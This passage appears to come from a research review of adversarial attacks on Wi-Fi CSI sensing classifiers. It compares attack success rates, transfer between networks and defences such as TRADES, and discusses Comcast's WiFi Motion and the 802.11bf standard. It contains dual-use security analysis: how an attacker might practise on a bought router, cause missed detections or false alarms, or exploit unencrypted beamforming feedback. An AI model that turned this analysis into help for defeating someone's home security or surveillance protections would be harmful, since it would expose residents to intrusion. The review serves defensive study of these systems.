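Gopalakrishnan and Hailes found activity recognition highly vulnerable, whereas identification of people showed "stark inherent resistance". But in the latest version of their paper, the attacks on activity recognition were untargeted and those on identification were targeted, so the comparison mixes the difficulty of the task with the difficulty of the attack.

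The earlier version tested both kinds of attack on both tasks, so the effect of the attack can be separated from the effect of the task. The table gives the average success rate of white-box attacks on the NTU-Fi recordings, which have the same format for activity recognition and person identification.

| | Six activities | 14 people |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 61.3% | 57.4% |
| Targeted | 47.6% | 33.8% |

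Comparing untargeted attacks on activities with targeted attacks on people gives a difference of 27.5 points. With the same kind of attack on both tasks, the difference is 3.9 points for untargeted attacks and 13.8 for targeted ones. Most of the apparent resistance disappears when the kind of attack is the same. The remaining difference for targeted attacks may partly reflect the number of labels. The untargeted row also includes DeepFool, which the targeted row does not, so the rows are less comparable than the columns.

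These figures suggest that an attacker could lock a genuine user out of an access-control system about as easily as disguise an activity, but would find it harder to pass as a chosen person. Similarly, Ma and colleagues found that impersonating a particular device's radio fingerprint took much more power than causing an error.

In the earlier version, some activities were also much easier to hide or imitate than others, and the pattern differed between two datasets even when the network design was the same.

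### Simple networks and transfer

According to the latest version, simple networks resisted attacks consistently better than the large sequence and vision models. The earlier version seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Attacks succeeded more often against its three smallest networks, which had 29,000 to 82,000 adjustable weights, than against the three larger ones, which had 227,000 to 11 million. On the NTU-Fi activities, the average success rate was 41.7% against the smaller networks and 26.9% against the larger ones.

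The two findings are compatible, because a simple network is not necessarily small. LeNet, a plain convolutional network, belonged to the larger group with 620,000 weights. All three of the smallest networks used an autoencoder to compress the CSI before classifying it, and their weakness may come from that compression rather than their size. Neither version shows that having fewer or more weights makes a network safer.

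Makers of routers and sensors need networks small enough to run on cheap hardware. The compressed networks classified clean recordings almost as well as the larger ones, so a manufacturer who tested only accuracy would have no reason to reject them.

Attacks transferred poorly between networks of different kinds. In the earlier version, untargeted perturbations at −20 dB gave these average success rates:

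| Network used to compute the attack | Network attacked | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Another compressed | 57.1% |
| Larger | Another larger | 2.2% |
| Compressed | Larger | 0.6% |
| Larger | Compressed | 2.5% |

The compressed networks all started from the same encoder, so an attack designed for one also partly targeted the others. Attacks transferred successfully between different designs less than 17% of the time, even at −10 dB. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that their altered preambles were much less effective against a network of a different design. These results are reassuring for a system with a private, unusual network, but much less so for products that share a common pretrained encoder.

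Yin and colleagues reported much better transfer, but they used universal perturbations and tested only convolutional networks. Universal perturbations may therefore transfer better than those fitted closely to a particular recording and network.

### Results of the defences

The earlier version compared ordinary adversarial training with TRADES, a variant that separates accuracy from stability. TRADES minimises

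J(x, y) + β · max D(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)),

where D measures how much the network's probabilities change under attack and β sets the weight of that change. The search for δ looks for the perturbation that changes the answer most, whether or not the answer was correct. SecureSense has a similar aim, but it uses fixed kinds of altered copies instead of searching for the worst one.

Training and testing both used projected gradient attacks at −20 dB. The score without an attack is the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, averaged over the labels. UT-HAR is another public activity dataset.

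| | UT-HAR, attack success | UT-HAR, clean score | NTU-Fi, attack success | NTU-Fi, clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger networks, adversarial training | 12.2% | 97.8% | 12.3% | 97.6% |
| Larger networks, TRADES | 14.3% | 96.4% | 10.1% | 96.3% |
| Compressed networks, adversarial training | 26.1% | 75.4% | 17.7% | 95.0% |
| Compressed networks, TRADES | 32.8% | 85.9% | 16.4% | 95.1% |

The larger networks gained robustness without losing accuracy on clean recordings, unlike Yin and colleagues' gesture networks. The compressed networks lost a lot of accuracy on clean UT-HAR recordings, where they had scored 93% to 95% before adversarial training. TRADES recovered about half of that loss, but more attacks succeeded.

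The test used the same kind and size of attack as the training, so these results do not show how the networks would perform against other methods or against the larger disturbances used over the air.

The latest version also covers the delay each defence would cause on small devices. Adversarial training adds no time per decision, so it is more practical than randomised smoothing for a router that has to classify movement continuously, although it offers no guarantee of robustness.

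### Why the over-the-air figures are higher

The constrained white-box attacks succeeded 19% to 27% of the time, while several over-the-air studies report 70% to 90%. Because the studies measured different things, this gap does not necessarily contradict the idea that physical limits weaken an attack.

| Study and reported result | Size of the disturbance | Victim | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
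| Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 19–27% | −40 to −5 dB, averaged | Five networks, averaged | Any wrong label |
| Li and colleagues, 90% | Factors of 0.5 to 3 on a subcarrier | One network | The chosen label |
| Zhou and colleagues, 70–74% | Strong enough to drown out the real movement | One gesture system | The chosen gesture, where the search found a pattern |
| Liu and colleagues, about 80% | Whole packets suppressed | Four systems | Any wrong label |
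| *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems*, 65–80 points | Up to the largest variation caused by movement | Four systems | Percentage points of accuracy lost |
| Kim and colleagues, over 50% | −4 dB | One live system | Relative loss of accuracy |

The attacker's knowledge cannot explain the gap, because the benchmark's white-box attacker has complete knowledge and most of the other attackers have less. The definition of success does not explain it either, since Li et al. and Zhou et al. achieved high success rates even when the attack had to produce a chosen label.

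The size of the disturbance probably explains much more. The benchmark's average includes perturbations with 1% of the signal's amplitude, which nobody would choose for an attack across a room. Its larger perturbations may also be smaller than they look. If Gopalakrishnan and Hailes measured the perturbation-to-signal ratio on the standardised input, as their formulas imply, the "signal" is the CSI's fluctuation, not its full strength. On a subcarrier that fluctuates by 10% of its average strength, a perturbation at −10 dB would be about 3% of the actual signal. Kim and colleagues' perturbation is about 20 times larger than that, at 63% of the preamble's strength on the usual conversion.

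Results also depend on which network is attacked. Li and colleagues got their 90% by attacking the same network they had used to compute the attack. A benchmark that averages over five networks includes the most resistant ones. An attacker has to defeat only the deployed network, but rarely gets to choose which one that is.

Kim and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on how much physical limits weaken an attack. Using recordings from three datasets, they compared their altered preambles with digital attacks that could edit the CSI freely. In the worst case, the preambles needed 1.6 dB more perturbation to halve the classifier's accuracy and 1.9 dB more to cut it by 80%. Sharing one preamble between antennas and working without knowledge of the future therefore weakened the attack only slightly. The digital attacks also relied on a surrogate model, so the comparison does not show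 how far the preambles fall short of a white-box attack.

These results are consistent if two kinds of limit have different effects. The limits a transmitter cannot avoid weakened an untargeted attack by less than 2 dB in that comparison. Requiring the disturbance to look like a natural channel as well weakened attacks much more in the benchmark. An attacker can ignore that requirement if nobody is watching. The benchmark's lower figures would become more relevant if the victim's system checked whether the CSI was plausible.

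The benchmark's recordings are also simpler than the signals a deployed system receives. They came from rooms with transmitters and receivers in fixed positions, and each recording contains one activity, already separated from the others. A deployed system has to find the beginning and end of each movement itself. That could make an attack harder to time, but the attacker also has hours to try, and a system that keeps learning from new data could gradually learn the wrong patterns.

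### Sensing products in 2026

The systems in these experiments recognise gestures, activities or people, while the largest Wi-Fi sensing product described in recent news coverage only detects movement, a much simpler task. TechSpot's *Comcast is turning your WiFi router into a basic home security system* (2026) reports that the American internet provider Comcast began offering this product, WiFi Motion, in August 2026. A software update lets existing routers detect movement from changes in the signals they exchange with devices such as televisions and printers. The feature costs nothing extra, and millions of homes already have a suitable router.

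WiFi Motion can send an alert when somebody moves, with separate settings for when residents are at home, away or asleep. It does not identify people. Comcast presents it as a basic level of security and still sells cameras and door sensors. The company also hopes to use the technology to help older people live at home longer, which could bring it closer to activity recognition.

The router maker Linksys launched a Wi-Fi sensing service in 2021 and later withdrew it. WiZ added Wi-Fi sensing to its light bulbs in 2023, and Philips Hue offers motion detection using ZigBee signals. 60 GHz radar is used for home monitoring and sensing inside vehicles, according to *Machine Learning-Powered Radio Frequency Sensing* (Santra, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

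The published attack rates do not carry over directly to a motion detector, which has only two outputs, "movement" and "no movement". A burglar needs the detector to miss real movement, while a prankster needs it to report movement in an empty house. Huang and colleagues found it easier to make a resting person look active than to hide large movements, which suggests that false alarms would be easier to cause. Nobody has published a test of any of these attacks on WiFi Motion.

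It is also unclear whether the product has the weaknesses that these attacks exploit. Comcast has spent three years improving its algorithms, but TechSpot does not report whether a neural network makes the decision or where any training data come from. If the algorithms are not trained on outside data, an attacker would have no way to flip the labels. A perturbation that overwhelms the signal could fool a simple threshold as well as a neural network.

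If millions of routers run the same software, an attacker can rent or buy one and practise attacks on it at home. The app shows live motion activity, so the attacker would see whether each attempt worked, but not the confidence values that Zhou and colleagues used in their search.

Public criticism of the product has concerned privacy. In the blog post *Wireless Routers as Motion Detectors*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls WiFi Motion a surveillance tool and highlights Comcast's statement that it may give motion data to third parties in legal cases without further notice to the customer. Kim and colleagues want residents to be able to disrupt this kind of unwanted monitoring. Customers can turn the feature off in the app, but a visitor or another member of the household may not be able to.

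### What the Wi-Fi sensing standard covers

The IEEE 802.11bf amendment, which Gopalakrishnan and Hailes date to September 2025, adds sensing to the Wi-Fi standard. It covers the ordinary Wi-Fi bands below 7 GHz and the 60 GHz band. It gives devices from different makers a common way to request and report measurements. Earlier researchers often needed modified drivers to extract CSI. According to *SoK*, a 2025 review of Wi-Fi biometrics (not the backdoor study with the same short title), devices can measure either ordinary traffic or packets sent specially for sensing.

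*Wi-Fi* (2025), a survey of the technology's first 25 years, explains that the amendment standardises the format of the measurement reports but leaves the sensing algorithms to manufacturers. A product can therefore follow the standard and still contain a classifier that no one has tested against adversarial examples or backdoors. A common format may also help an attacker train a surrogate model, since measurements from different makers' devices will look more alike.

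Accounts of the standard's security differ. Han and colleagues' survey, written in April 2025, before the final version appeared, found that the framework did not yet address security and privacy or give guidance on attacks. *Towards Lawful ISAC in Cellular Networks* (2026), which deals with combined sensing and communication, reports that the approved standard uses secure session keys and changing device addresses to protect privacy. It adds that the router or the user's device processes the data locally, but that the standard does not specify where the results may go.

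The later account is the better source on privacy features, but it does not address Han and colleagues' complaint about attacks. Changing addresses makes a device harder to track but has no effect on a disturbance in the room. Session keys can stop an outsider from posing as a trusted device, but they cannot reveal a false label in the training data and, like secret preambles, they do not stop a relay or a compromised router.

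Sensing under the standard also builds largely on Wi-Fi's existing beamforming procedures, whose unencrypted feedback Zhang and colleagues exploited. *Path to Diversity* (2026) warns that outsiders can also use this feedback to infer whether a room is occupied or what somebody is typing. Encrypting the feedback would stop outsiders from reading it, but they could still transmit interference.

### Reports of attacks outside research

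The coverage of Wi-Fi sensing products described here contains no report of an adversarial example, label flipping or a backdoor being used against a system in ordinary use. It comes from a single news search for Wi-Fi products. The search was not specifically for attacks and did not cover incident databases, lists of software vulnerabilities or radar products, so it could easily have missed a documented case.

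Even a thorough search might miss real attacks, because they would be hard to recognise. If WiFi Motion failed to report an intruder, the owner would have little reason to suspect an attack, because an ordinary failure would look the same in the app. Comcast warns that the size and layout of the home, the building materials and the position of the devices all affect detection, and it does not guarantee performance. To distinguish an attack from an ordinary failure, an investigator would probably need the raw CSI from the time of the incident.

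There are also reasons to expect few attacks so far. WiFi Motion is only a few months old, and a burglar could defeat it much more easily by cutting the power or blocking the Wi-Fi channel. It doesn't recognise falls or identify people, so no one would need to attack it to hide a fall or pass as someone else. The absence of reported attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well such systems would resist one.
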